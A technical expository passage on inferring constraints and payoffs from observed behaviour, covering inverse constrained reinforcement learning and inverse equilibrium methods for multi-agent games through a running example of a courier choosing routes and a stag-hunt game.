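Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Suppose carts may enter the market only after the courier has collected a permit from the town hall. He crosses the market on days when he has the permit, so the demonstrations rule out a ban on the market itself. The methods above would therefore miss the rule unless the state records whether he has the permit. The temporal-logic formula "not in the market until at the town hall" expresses the rule directly.

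*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to search for constraints written as temporal-logic formulas. The algorithm starts with simple formulas built from "next", "eventually", "always", "until" and "release", each with adjustable thresholds. It then swaps parts between formulas and mutates them by inserting, replacing or deleting operators. A formula scores well if many of the learner's earlier trajectories violate it, but scores zero if even one demonstration does. A penalty on length favours simpler formulas.

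After each search, reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns a high reward while obeying the best formula found so far. The learner may not be able to tell whether a trajectory obeys the formula until the trajectory ends, so it gets little guidance before then. The program therefore adds a memory of the relevant past events to the state and spreads the penalty for a violation over the steps of the trajectory.

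Cho and colleagues report that their method commits fewer violations than existing methods on four simulated tasks and earns rewards close to the expert's. They also transferred a learned rule to a real robot arm that had to insert a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the two in contact, and the rule still worked when they tilted the hole. The learned rules are formulas, so people can read and check them before a robot uses them, which is hard to do with a neural network. But if even one demonstration breaks the true rule, that rule scores zero.

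### Telling a constraint from a penalty

Suppose the observer has now seen 100 trips, all through the park, and is sure that the market road saves time worth 2 units. A courier banned from the market would take the park every time, but one who dislikes the market by 10 units would still take the park on 99.97% of trips. The record is therefore only about 1.03 times as likely under the ban as under this dislike.

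Raising the payoff of going through the market helps distinguish a dislike of the market from a ban on it. If a customer offers a bonus worth 12 units for delivery through the market, a courier who dislikes it gains 2 + 12 − 10 = 4 units by going there and does so on 98% of trips. A courier who obeys a ban still goes through the park, so one park trip when the bonus is offered favours the ban by about 56 to 1.

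A courier who disliked the market by 30 units would also turn down this bonus. Each refusal shows only that any penalty is probably larger than what he gave up. No finite bonus can therefore distinguish a ban from every possible penalty, but the observer may be able to rule out all the plausible ones. Bonuses are unnecessary if the payoffs already vary, for example because some parcels are urgent.

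The same approach works for soft constraints. If crossing the market saves time worth 2 units, a courier who dislikes the market by 4 units produces the 88–12 split, and so does a courier whose rule allows 12 market trips in 100. If the market becomes 1 unit more attractive, the first courier crosses it on 27% of trips, while the second still crosses it on 12%.

An observer can be sure that a ban exists without knowing what it covers. If the left turn at home is the only way to the market, a ban on the turn and a ban on the square remove the same trips, so the likelihood method cannot distinguish them. The two bans lead to different trips once the turns swap destinations, just as a dislike of the turn and a dislike of the square do. An inferred constraint therefore transfers to a new environment only if the observer has correctly identified what it covers.

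A constraint that never affects an agent's behaviour cannot be inferred from that behaviour. If a by-law allows at most 90 market trips in 100 and the courier would make only 88 anyway, the by-law doesn't change his trips.

### Why a constraint folded into the reward does not transfer

An observer might treat every constraint as a penalty. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows when this works and when it fails. In its setting, the observer knows the constraints and infers the reward, which is the reverse of the usual ICRL problem.

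Suppose the market is worth 2 units more than the park, so the courier would like to cross it on 88% of trips, but a by-law limits him to 75% and he uses the whole allowance. An observer who ignores the by-law infers a difference of only ln(75/25), or about 1.1 units. The missing 0.9 is the by-law's Lagrange multiplier. A courier with no by-law but a penalty of 0.9 units per crossing would make the same trips. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that such a multiplier exists whenever the agent has an entropy bonus (or another strictly convex regulariser) and can satisfy the constraints with some slack. The reward with the penalty folded in therefore reproduces the courier's behaviour exactly in the observed environment.

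The multiplier changes with the rewards, the transitions and the cap. The table shows how often the courier crosses the market and how often the folded reward of 1.1 predicts it will.

| Change | Actual share of market trips | Prediction from the folded reward |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 75% | 75% |
| The town lifts the cap | 88% | 75% |
| A toll of 1 unit on the market | 73% | 52% |
| A bonus of 1 unit for the market | 75% | 89% |

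With the toll, the courier no longer wants to use his whole allowance, so the by-law has no effect and its multiplier should be zero. With the bonus, a robot that followed the folded reward would break the by-law.

Including the by-law in the model avoids these errors but leaves the reward less certain. A courier who values the market at 20 units more than the park also crosses on exactly 75% of trips, so every gap of 1.1 units or more fits the record. If the town lifts the cap, the forecast can be anything from 75% to nearly 100%. In general, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when a constraint is at its limit, the observer can alter the reward by potential shaping, and also by adding any positive multiple of the constraint's cost, without changing the behaviour. A reward inferred in this way gives the right behaviour under all small changes in the transitions and all possible caps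 only if the data determine it up to a constant.

Restricting the form of the reward can achieve this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a matrix-rank test that an observer who knows the transitions can run in advance. A reward with a free weight on "market" fails this test, because the by-law's cost also counts market trips. A reward that depends only on minutes of travel can pass if the other roads also differ in length, since the courier's choices among those roads show how much he cares about time.

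### Forbidding everything the agent never did

ICRL has its own trivial solution. If the observer allows any set of states and actions as a constraint, the constraint that maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations forbids everything the agent never did. After three trips through the park, this constraint would rule out the market, the canal road, the hill road and the rest of the town. A robot that obeyed it could repeat the same delivery but could never deliver a parcel to the canal.

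A common remedy is to favour fewer or smaller constraints. Scobee and Sastry limit the number of bans through their stopping rule. Malik and colleagues penalise the average of 1 − φ, so that the network forbids something only if doing so improves the fit enough. Zhang and colleagues look for violations only where the agent could have earned more, so the hill road, which is worse than the park, would give no evidence of a ban. A separate term in their training objective keeps the expert's own actions from looking far safer than they need to. In each case, the observer has to decide how strong the preference for fewer or smaller constraints should be.

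Demonstrations of other tasks can provide evidence that a road is open. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, assume that tasks have different rewards but share the same constraint. For example, a household robot should not break plates, whether it is serving food or clearing the table. Similarly, if the courier delivers a parcel on the canal road, the observer learns that the road is open, even if the three earlier park trips suggested it was closed.

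Kim and colleagues set up the problem as a game. For each task, a policy player earns as much reward as it can under the current constraint. A constraint player then picks the constraint for which the policies' violations, summed over all tasks, most exceed the experts'. For a single task, they prove that one of the resulting constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and violates the true constraint no more than the expert does, up to an error that shrinks with more rounds. This holds even if the learned constraint is not the true one.

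Recovering the true constraint everywhere requires much more. The proof by Kim and colleagues uses as many different experts as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must behave optimally and give up reward because of the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. A small town with 20 states and two actions in each would need 40 such experts. Performing well on average over new tasks of the same kind requires fewer, because the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

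Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated ant in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but the experts had learned not to. With demonstrations of one task, the program inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining the ten also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

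This approach can be too permissive if the demonstrators don't all share the constraint. If one of them is an ambulance driver who is allowed to cross the market, pooling his trips with the courier's would lead to the inference that everyone may cross it.

### Inferring the reward and the constraint together

In practice, the observer often knows neither the reward nor the constraint. Suppose the courier either likes the market by 2 units or dislikes it by 2, and the market is either open or closed, with all four combinations equally likely at first. After ten trips through the park, the probability that the market is closed is about 88%, but the probability that he dislikes it is only 56%. After 100 such trips, the market is almost certainly closed, and the probability that he dislikes it is back to 50%, because he would avoid a closed market whether or not he liked it.

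Even the conclusion about the ban depends on the candidates. If the possible dislike is 10 units instead of 2, a courier who has it almost never crosses the market, even when free to do so. After 100 park trips, the probability of a ban is only about two thirds, and further trips hardly change it.

Observing the agent without the constraint can show whether a constraint or a preference explains its behavior. Scobee and Sastry did this in their obstacle experiment by learning the reward from people in the empty room. If the courier took the market route on 88 of 100 trips before a by-law and on none afterwards, the earlier trips indicate a gain of 2 units from that route, and the later ones suggest a ban. The observer has to assume that the courier's tastes did not change between the two periods.

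Choices among permitted options can also help an observer infer a constraint if the reward has the same form everywhere. Suppose that, compared with the park, the canal road saves 5 minutes and the market saves 10. The courier takes the canal road on 73 trips, the park on 27 and the market on none. This ratio implies that saving 5 minutes is worth about 1 unit of reward to him. The market should then be worth about 2 units more than the park, and he should have taken it on about two thirds of his trips, so something other than time keeps him out. It could be a ban or a strong dislike, and the observer could tell which only by seeing whether he crosses the market for a larger reward.

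Several methods infer a task's goals and constraints together. Park and colleagues (2019) use a Bayesian model, and Jang and colleagues (2023) decompose a learned reward to separate the constraint from the task.

If the goal is only to act safely, the observer may not need to know the reward. Lindner and colleagues (2023) treat any mixture of demonstrated safe policies as safe. This is sound for caps on expected cost, because a mixture's expected cost is the weighted average of its policies' expected costs. For example, if one courier crosses the market on 10% of trips and another on 20%, and both obey the same by-law, then crossing on 15% must be allowed too. But Kim and colleagues point out that a robot restricted to such mixtures can only recombine what the demonstrators did, so it may do very badly at a new task.

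## Inferring payoffs from the play of several agents

In an earlier example, the courier avoids the market because another cart is there three days in four. An empty market is worth 1 unit more to him than the park, and a shared one 3 units less. A single-agent method would treat the average, −2, as his preference for the market itself, so its forecasts would fail once the other driver changed his habits.

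An observer can treat the carter as part of the environment, like a traffic jam that comes with some probability, only if the carter doesn't respond to the courier. Suppose that he does, that both have the same payoffs, and that each picks a road without seeing the other's choice. If each goes to the market on 25% of days, the market's average value to the other is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as the park's, and neither gains by changing. Now the town charges the courier, but not the carter, a toll of 0.5 units for crossing the market. A single-agent model predicts that the courier crosses less often. But if both still randomise in equilibrium, the carter must go to the market on only 12.5% of days to make it worth as much to the courier as the park again. The courier still goes on 25% of days, because that keeps the carter indifferent, so the courier's frequencies reflect the carter's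 payoffs and not his own.

### Assumptions that replace optimality

The observer needs an assumption about how the players' choices fit together. Write P(a) for the share of rounds in which the joint action a occurs, aᵢ for player i's part of it, a₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The main candidates are:

- Nash equilibrium: the players randomise independently, and uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every other policy π′ᵢ that player i could use.
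- Correlated equilibrium: the players may follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and no player gains by playing y whenever the signal recommends x. For all x and y, Σ P(x, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, with the sum taken over the others' actions.
- Coarse correlated equilibrium: no player gains by ignoring the signal and always playing the same action y. For all y, Σ P(a) [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, with the sum taken over all joint actions.
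- Quantal response equilibrium: each player uses softmax choice on expected payoffs, so πᵢ(x) is proportional to exp(E[uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ)]/σ), where the expectation is over the others' policies, which are softmax too.
- No-regret learning: over T rounds, no fixed action would have earned a player much more than he did earn. For all y, (1/T) Σ [uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≤ ε, with the sum taken over the rounds and ε shrinking towards zero as T grows.

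Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. No-regret learning is the most plausible assumption about people who play repeatedly, because it does not require them to have found an equilibrium already. Their record of play still approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, so their actions can become correlated without an outside signal such as a traffic light.

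### From counts to inequalities

Suppose that an observer watches the courier and the carter for 100 days and counts:

| | Carter in the market | Carter in the park |
|---|---|---|
| Courier in the market | 5 | 35 |
| Courier in the park | 35 | 25 |

Suppose the park is worth 0 to the courier whatever the carter does, the market is worth e to the courier if the carter is not there, and it is worth −s if the carter is. The observer wants to infer e and s.

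On his 40 market days, the courier found the market empty 35 times and shared it 5 times. If he is in a correlated equilibrium, he would not have done better in the park on those days, so 35e − 5s ≥ 0. On his 60 park days, he would have found the market empty 25 times and shared it 35 times. He would not have done better there, so 25e − 35s ≤ 0. If s is positive, the two inequalities together say that

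s/7 ≤ e ≤ 1.4s.

The payoffs of 1 and −3 satisfy both inequalities, and so do 10 and −30. Payoffs of zero for everything also satisfy them, as a reward of zero does for a single agent. The lower limit is estimated from only five shared days, so it is less certain than the upper limit.

With two actions per player, the coarse inequalities are the same as these, because "always go to the market" changes only what the courier does on his park days. If the two players are still learning and have an average regret of up to 0.1 units a day, the zeros become ±10 over the 100 days. With s = 3, this widens the range for e from 0.43–4.2 to 0.14–4.6.

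A Nash equilibrium requires the men to choose independently, which does not fit this record. Each man goes to the market on 40% of days, so independent choices would put both there on about 16 days in 100, but the observer counted 5. Had the counts been 16, 24, 24 and 36, the two inequalities would have been 24e ≥ 16s and 36e ≤ 24s, which together imply e = ⅔s. The stronger assumption therefore gives a more precise answer, but only when the data fit it. Quantal response also requires independent choices. Applied to the 40% shares alone at temperature 1, it gives 0.6e − 0.4s = ln(40/60), so an observer who knew that e = 1 would infer s ≈ 2.5.

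### Why inference can be easier than prediction

The inequalities are linear in the payoffs because the observer already knows how often each joint action occurs. Finding a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs requires solving for several players' probabilities at once, and these multiply each other. That problem is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for it. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that the payoffs consistent with an observed equilibrium can form a convex set even when the game's equilibria do not.

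A second difficulty is that payoff tables grow quickly with the number of players. But if ten couriers each choose between two roads, and each courier's payoff depends only on his road and how many others take it, 20 numbers describe his payoffs instead of 1,024. Computer scientists call such a game succinct. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) defines a succinct game as one in which a short description specifies all the payoffs and a fast algorithm can use it to compute any player's payoff for any joint action.

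Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers showed in 2015 that an observer can find payoffs consistent with a given correlated equilibrium of a succinct game in polynomial time. For the ten couriers, the observer has only 20 switches between roads to check. The problem becomes NP-hard in general if the observer must also infer the structure of the game, such as which couriers affect each other.

Forecasting play from the inferred payoffs can be harder than inferring them. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that finding some correlated equilibrium of a succinct game takes polynomial time whenever expected payoffs are easy to compute, as they are in most games that computer scientists study. But finding a coarse correlated equilibrium with a high total payoff can be intractable. So an observer who thinks the players have settled on such an equilibrium may be able to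 infer their payoffs but not predict what they would do in a changed game.

### Maximum-entropy inverse equilibrium

Real players seldom satisfy the inequalities exactly, so Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, do not require them to. They model payoffs as a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights w. The *regret* of a deviation is what a player would gain on average by making it. They require a predicted distribution of joint actions whose largest regret is no greater than that of the observed play, whatever w is. The prediction is therefore at least as close to equilibrium under the players' true weights as the observed play was.

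A condition on every possible w looks impossible to check, but it is equivalent to a finite set of linear constraints. Each deviation changes the features by some average amount, and under the prediction this change must equal a weighted average of the changes that the deviations produce in the observed play. Many distributions meet these constraints, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, as maximum-entropy IRL does for one agent. The solution is

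P(a) ∝ exp(−Σ θ_f · r_f(a)),

where the sum runs over deviations f, r_f(a) is the change in features that f would bring at the joint action a, and θ_f is a fitted vector of weights. A joint action becomes unlikely if it gives someone a strong reason to deviate. The method fits a separate θ_f for each deviation, so it predicts behaviour more directly than it recovers payoffs. Waugh and colleagues obtain a single set of payoff weights by averaging the vectors.

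The observer has to estimate only the average regrets, not the probability of every joint action, so the number of observations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of deviations and features. Waugh and colleagues tested this on a simulated rush hour with seven drivers, four routes each and over 16,000 joint actions. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting joint actions became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000 observations.

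They then changed the game and used log loss, the average number of bits of surprise at what the drivers do, to compare the forecasts with those of logistic regression. The true distribution has a log loss of about 2.7, and a uniform guess has one of about 6.8.

| Change | Logistic regression | Inverse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| An eighth driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.50 | 3.14 |
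| Roadworks on the main road | 3.35 | 2.97 |

The simulated drivers followed an equilibrium with a nearly maximal total payoff. The method does not favor such equilibria, so more data alone would not have closed the remaining gap.

### Games that unfold over time

In a Markov game, each player's reward and the next state depend on all players' actions. Xiaomin Lin and colleagues developed a Bayesian method for the zero-sum case, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that both players follow minimax policies, which do as well as possible against the opponent's most damaging reply. Lin and colleagues later addressed several kinds of equilibrium in general-sum games, where the players' interests can partly coincide.

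The prior matters a great deal here. If the observer treats the courier's and carter's counts as an exact correlated equilibrium, the counts rule out every payoff pair that violates the inequalities, but all the remaining pairs explain them equally well. Suppose the observer initially thinks every ratio e/s between 0 and 2 is equally likely. The counts rule out ratios outside the range from 1/7 to 1.4, which raises the probability that e is smaller than s from 50% to 68%. Ratios within that range remain equally likely, as they were under the prior.

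Lantao Yu and colleagues (2019) extended adversarial IRL to several agents, with a separate discriminator and reward function for each. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, restate the behavioural model behind it as

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ exp(E[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]/σ),

where the expectation is over the other agents' policies. This is quantal response with long-run action values in place of immediate payoffs. Noisy choice makes the model easier to fit to human data than exact equilibrium, but the agents' policies appear on both sides of the formula, so training has to adjust them together.

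Haynam and colleagues simplify the problem by learning the averaged action value directly. If the others' policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so the IQ-Learn objective applies. They then use a second network to search for a reward over joint actions whose average matches. They report large gains over earlier methods in three simulated environments, one of them a crossing with four cars. But averaging loses information. The courier's average of −2 fits payoffs of 1 and −3, but also 4 and −4, and the two pairs lead to different forecasts if the carter changes his habits.

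Goktas and colleagues turn the inference into a contest between two programs. The first picks payoff parameters θ that make the observed policies x look like an equilibrium. The second picks a deviation yᵢ for each player that makes them look as bad as possible:

min over θ, max over y, of Σ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(x; θ)], with the sum taken over players.

If the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium for some θ, the solutions are exactly the values of θ for which they are an equilibrium. When each player's payoff is concave in their own action and each gain from deviating is convex in θ, alternating small steps by the two programs reduce the error to ε in a number of steps that grows no faster than 1/ε².

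This requires the observer to know the form of the game and be able to compute, for any candidate θ and any policies, each player's payoff and how it changes with θ. For Markov games, a simulator that returns sampled rewards, transition probabilities and their gradients is enough, under some further conditions. The number of steps is still polynomial, but the bound grows with 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error ε can take about 1,000 times as many steps. If the observer has only recorded histories and does not know the policies, the program must find an equilibrium as well as the payoffs. In that case, Goktas and colleagues guarantee only that it finds a point where small changes bring no improvement, but they report that the approach predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method.

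### Noisy and inconsistent equilibria

Measurement errors and imperfect players can leave the observer with a set of records that no interesting payoffs explain exactly. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, measure how far each candidate falls short. For one observed joint action x̂, their loss is

Σ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ; θ) − Uᵢ(x̂; θ)],

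where the sum runs over players and each maximum over what player i could have done instead. It is the total that the players could gain if each changed his own action while the others kept to theirs. For a single observation this is the quantity that Goktas and colleagues minimise. Feik and colleagues average it over many imperfect observations and study what noise does to it.

The loss is convex in θ when payoffs are linear in θ, because the gain from each deviation is then also linear in θ. The maximum of linear functions is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions. Each step of a descent method computes best responses one player at a time and does not need to solve for an equilibrium. Doubling θ doubles the loss, so the observer has to fix the scale, for example by requiring the parameters to be non-negative and sum to 1.

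The usual alternative, the inverse variational inequality, uses only the slope of each player's payoff at the observed action. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same good at a price of 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each produces 4. A recording error lists the first firm's output as 5, so the price appears to be 3.

- By total gain: the first firm could raise its profit from 15 to 16 by producing 4, and the second from 12 to 12.25 by producing 3.5. The loss is 1.25.
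- By slope: the first firm appears to gain 2 for every unit it cuts and the second 1. Following these slopes all the way down to zero output gives a loss of 2 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 14.

So the true parameters score much worse on the second measure. An estimator that uses slopes can lower its loss by choosing parameters that make profit hardly depend on output, but these parameters predict badly.

Feik and colleagues prove that their loss never exceeds the slope-based one and is at least (μ − L/2) times the squared distance between the observed action and the nearest equilibrium that θ predicts. μ measures how strongly the slopes of the players' payoffs push them back towards equilibrium, and L measures how sharply a player's payoff can curve as his own action changes. If μ is larger than L/2, a small loss guarantees a good prediction. In the two-firm example the factor μ − L/2 is zero, so the bound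 guarantees nothing, but the factor becomes positive if production costs rise with the square of output.

Both methods were tested on a simulated Cournot competition, a market in which firms choose how much to produce. Twenty firms sold in seven markets where demand varied from one observation to the next. In each of 50 games, the methods were given 20 noisy equilibria and had to predict new ones. With almost no noise, both predicted nearly perfectly. When the noise exceeded about 5% of the equilibrium outputs, the error of the slope-based method rose sharply, while that of the new loss grew slowly. At high noise, more data made predictions worse with the slope-based method and better with the new loss.

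The noise in this test was random, with no consistent direction. Firms that secretly collude would depart from equilibrium in the same direction every time, and averaging would not remove that bias. The two losses are also identical when each payoff is linear in the player's own action. This includes players who choose probabilities over a few actions, so switching losses would not help with the courier and the carter.

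### Tests on traffic, experiments and hotels

*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares equilibrium assumptions on two drivers in a traffic simulator, who each go or wait at a crossing without traffic lights. One method fits a correlated equilibrium by maximum likelihood. Another assumes that each driver makes a softmax choice in reply to the other's last action, rather than to the other's average behaviour as in quantal response.

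When a signal told the drivers what to do, the correlated method predicted 86.4% of actions correctly, against 41.8% for an older method that enforces the equilibrium inequalities without fitting the distribution of play. Without a signal, the model of replies reached 72.6%, but Aguirre Salazar and colleagues give no figure for the other methods in that case, so the size of its advantage is unknown. Predicting actions well also does not guarantee accurate payoff estimates. In an abstract version of the game with true weights between 0.3 and 0.7, the correlated method's estimates were still off by 0.084 on average after 2,000 rounds, even though the data came from the equilibrium it assumes.

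An extended version of *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) reports two tests on data from people. In the first, groups of four students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that paid less the more of them entered, producing 30,000 observations. With expected payoff as the only feature, the inverse equilibrium method predicted the students' choices better than logistic regression at every sample size. When both methods also had summaries of earlier rounds, the gap narrowed, and logistic regression did better on small samples. Much of what looks like strategy in this game seems to be a reaction to recent results, which a model can capture without assuming an equilibrium.

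The second test used the decisions of hotel chains in Texas. Quarterly tax records from 40 counties over fifteen years gave 2,205 observations of whether each of six mid-priced chains opened a hotel, closed one or did nothing. In over 80% of cases, no chain acted. A baseline that used only the frequencies of past outcomes had a log loss of 1.58 bits. Logistic regression with data on each county's population, income and building rules improved on this by 2.6%, single-agent IRL by 4.3% and the inverse equilibrium method by 6.3%.

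All three methods were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act. The game-theoretic method did better only at predicting which chain would act, as one would expect if chains watch their competitors. Its gain over the baseline was small, about a tenth of a bit per decision. The model also treats the six chains as identical apart from their existing hotels, which Waugh and colleagues acknowledge is wrong, so its fitted weights describe the payoffs of an average chain rather than those of any particular one.

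## What equilibrium play does not reveal about payoffs

In a version of the stag hunt, a game studied by game theorists, two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag on a quarter of days. Stag and hare then have the same expected payoff, since ¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1 = ¾.

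Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an observer learns from watching such hunters go after stag every day. If the observer assumes the hunters are playing a Nash equilibrium, they learn only one inequality per hunter, which is that when the partner hunts stag, the payoff from hunting stag is at least as high as the payoff from hunting hare. The payoffs when the partner hunts hare can be anything. The table compares the true game with two others that satisfy the inequalities, listing the first hunter's payoff first.

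| First hunter, second hunter | True game | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In Game A, hunting stag is better than hunting hare by 2 if the partner hunts stag and by 1 if the partner hunts hare. Stag strictly dominates, so the only equilibrium is for both to hunt stag. An observer who settled on Game A would expect a pair of hare hunters to switch to stag, but in the true game neither gains by switching alone.

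Game B has the opposite problem. Suppose the first hunter goes for stag and the second for hare. The first gets −1 and would get −10 by switching. The second gets 2 either way. Neither gains by deviating, so this is an equilibrium, as is the same pair of choices with the roles swapped. Every pair of policies in which at least one hunter always goes for stag is an equilibrium of Game B.

All optimal policies for a single agent with a given reward have the same value, but the three equilibria of the true stag hunt are worth 3, 1 and 0.75 to each hunter.

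### The Nash gap

Since equilibria differ in value, comparing values is a poor way to judge inferred payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi use the *Nash gap* instead. Take the policies π̂ that the players would follow under the inferred payoffs, and calculate how much any one player could gain by deviating, measured by the true payoffs:

gap(π̂) = max over i and πᵢ of [Vᵢ(πᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂)].

The gap is zero if π̂ is a Nash equilibrium of the true game and positive otherwise. Suppose an engineer builds two hunting robots from Game B, and they settle on the first hunting hare and the second hunting stag. In the true game both get 0. The first could get 3 by switching to stag, and the second could get 1 by switching to hare, so the gap is 3, the larger gain. Robots built from Game A would both hunt stag, and the gap would be 0 even though Game A is also wrong.

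Players can have a zero gap and still do badly. Two robots that both hunt hare have a gap of 0 but earn a third of what they could. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, add that the gap holds the other players' policies fixed, so it ignores how they would react if one player changed its policy. This suits a robot whose opponents never adapt, which is rarely the case.

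### The feasible set and its sample bound

For games that unfold over time, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total that player i can expect if the players take the joint action a in state s and then return to their observed policies. Payoffs are feasible if and only if, for every player i, state s and action x,

Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, x, a₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s) if player i sometimes uses x in s, and ≤ Vᵢ(s) if he never does,

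with the sum taken over the others' actions. The payoffs themselves are then rᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′). The free choice of Vᵢ is potential shaping again.

The larger freedom comes from the weights π₋ᵢ. If nobody randomises, every joint action in which somebody else deviates has weight zero, and its Q can take any value. Ten couriers with two roads have 1,024 payoffs each, and one observed equilibrium without randomisation places a single inequality on each courier's 1,024. (An explicit formula in the main text of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper fixes these weightless payoffs as well. That formula would exclude their own Games A and B, so the condition above, which follows their appendix, is the one to use.)

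They also propose a stricter definition, in which payoffs are feasible only if they preserve every equilibrium of the original game. This would narrow the possible payoffs considerably in the stag hunt. Knowing that both hunting hare is an equilibrium rules out Games A and B, and the equilibrium in which the hunters randomize implies that the advantage of hunting stag when the other hunts stag is three times the advantage of hunting hare when the other hunts hare. But hunters who have settled on stag never play the other two equilibria, and computing even one equilibrium of a general game is intractable.

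How much data does the original feasible set require? Freihaut and Ramponi assume a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and joint action. Up to logarithmic factors, their method needs a number of samples of order

β² R² S × (|A₁| × … × |Aₙ|) / [(1 − β)⁴ ε²],

where R is the largest possible payoff, S the number of states, |Aᵢ| the number of actions open to player i, and ε the permitted Nash gap. The action counts multiply because recovering a payoff from its Q requires the transition probabilities after that joint action, and there is one joint action for each combination. An eleventh courier doubles the bound. Freihaut and Ramponi note that worst-case bounds for learning a Nash equilibrium from known rewards grow in the same way.

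The guarantee is about estimating the feasible set, not the true payoffs. For every member of the exact feasible set, the estimated set contains one whose equilibrium has a gap of at most ε. The reverse also holds, so the method cannot meet the guarantee by returning every payoff function. The stag hunt has no transitions to learn. If the observer knows that the hunters do not randomise, they can learn everything the equilibrium can show them in a single day, and Games A and B both remain in the set.

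### What noisy choice identifies

Players who sometimes take every action reveal more. Suppose each makes a softmax choice on expected payoffs, as in a quantal response equilibrium, and the observer knows the temperatures. Then for any two actions x and y of player i,

σᵢ ln [πᵢ(x) / πᵢ(y)] = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ)].

The observer can compute the left side from frequencies. The right side is a difference between averages, so play identifies, up to a constant, each player's payoff for each of his own actions, averaged over what the others do. In games played over time, the state values can also be chosen freely. Play does not identify the individual payoffs that make up each average.

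Freihaut and Ramponi return to the stag hunt with temperatures of 2 for the first hunter and 1 for the second. The first then hunts stag on about 78.4% of days and the second on 89.4%. Let u be the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag, and v the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare. If both hunters have the same payoffs, the two frequencies give

0.894u − 0.106v = 2.58 and 0.784u − 0.216v = 2.14,

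so u is about 3 and v about 1, as in the true game. Game A has u = 2 and v = −1, and Game B has u = 0 and v = −9, so neither fits. The levels remain unknown, because adding 100 to both of a hunter's payoffs against a stag-hunting partner changes nothing he does.

Much of this precision comes from assuming that the hunters have the same payoffs. Without that assumption, each equation has its own u and v, and the frequencies also fit a game in which stag dominates. In that game, stag's advantage over hare is about 2.8 units for the first hunter and 2.4 for the second when the partner hunts stag, and 1 unit for either when the partner hunts hare. Inferring this game would repeat the mistake made with Game A. The difference in temperatures also matters, because if the hunters had the same temperature and chose stag equally often, the second equation would repeat the first.

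Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on entropy-regularised play to make the equilibrium unique, citing earlier work on competitive games. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium is unique at temperatures of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 0.2 for both hunters, there are three equilibria, in which each hunts stag on about 0.8%, 17% or nearly 100% of days. Inference still works because the equations above hold at any of them, but forecasting fails because the payoffs no longer determine which equilibrium the hunters will reach.

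Payoffs are also harder to estimate when some actions are rare. To recover one payoff from an average over the opponent's actions, the observer must know or assume the other payoffs in that average, then divide by the probability of the opponent's action. Dividing by a small probability magnifies any error. For softmax players, Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest probability with which a player takes any action, so halving Δ multiplies the bound by 16.

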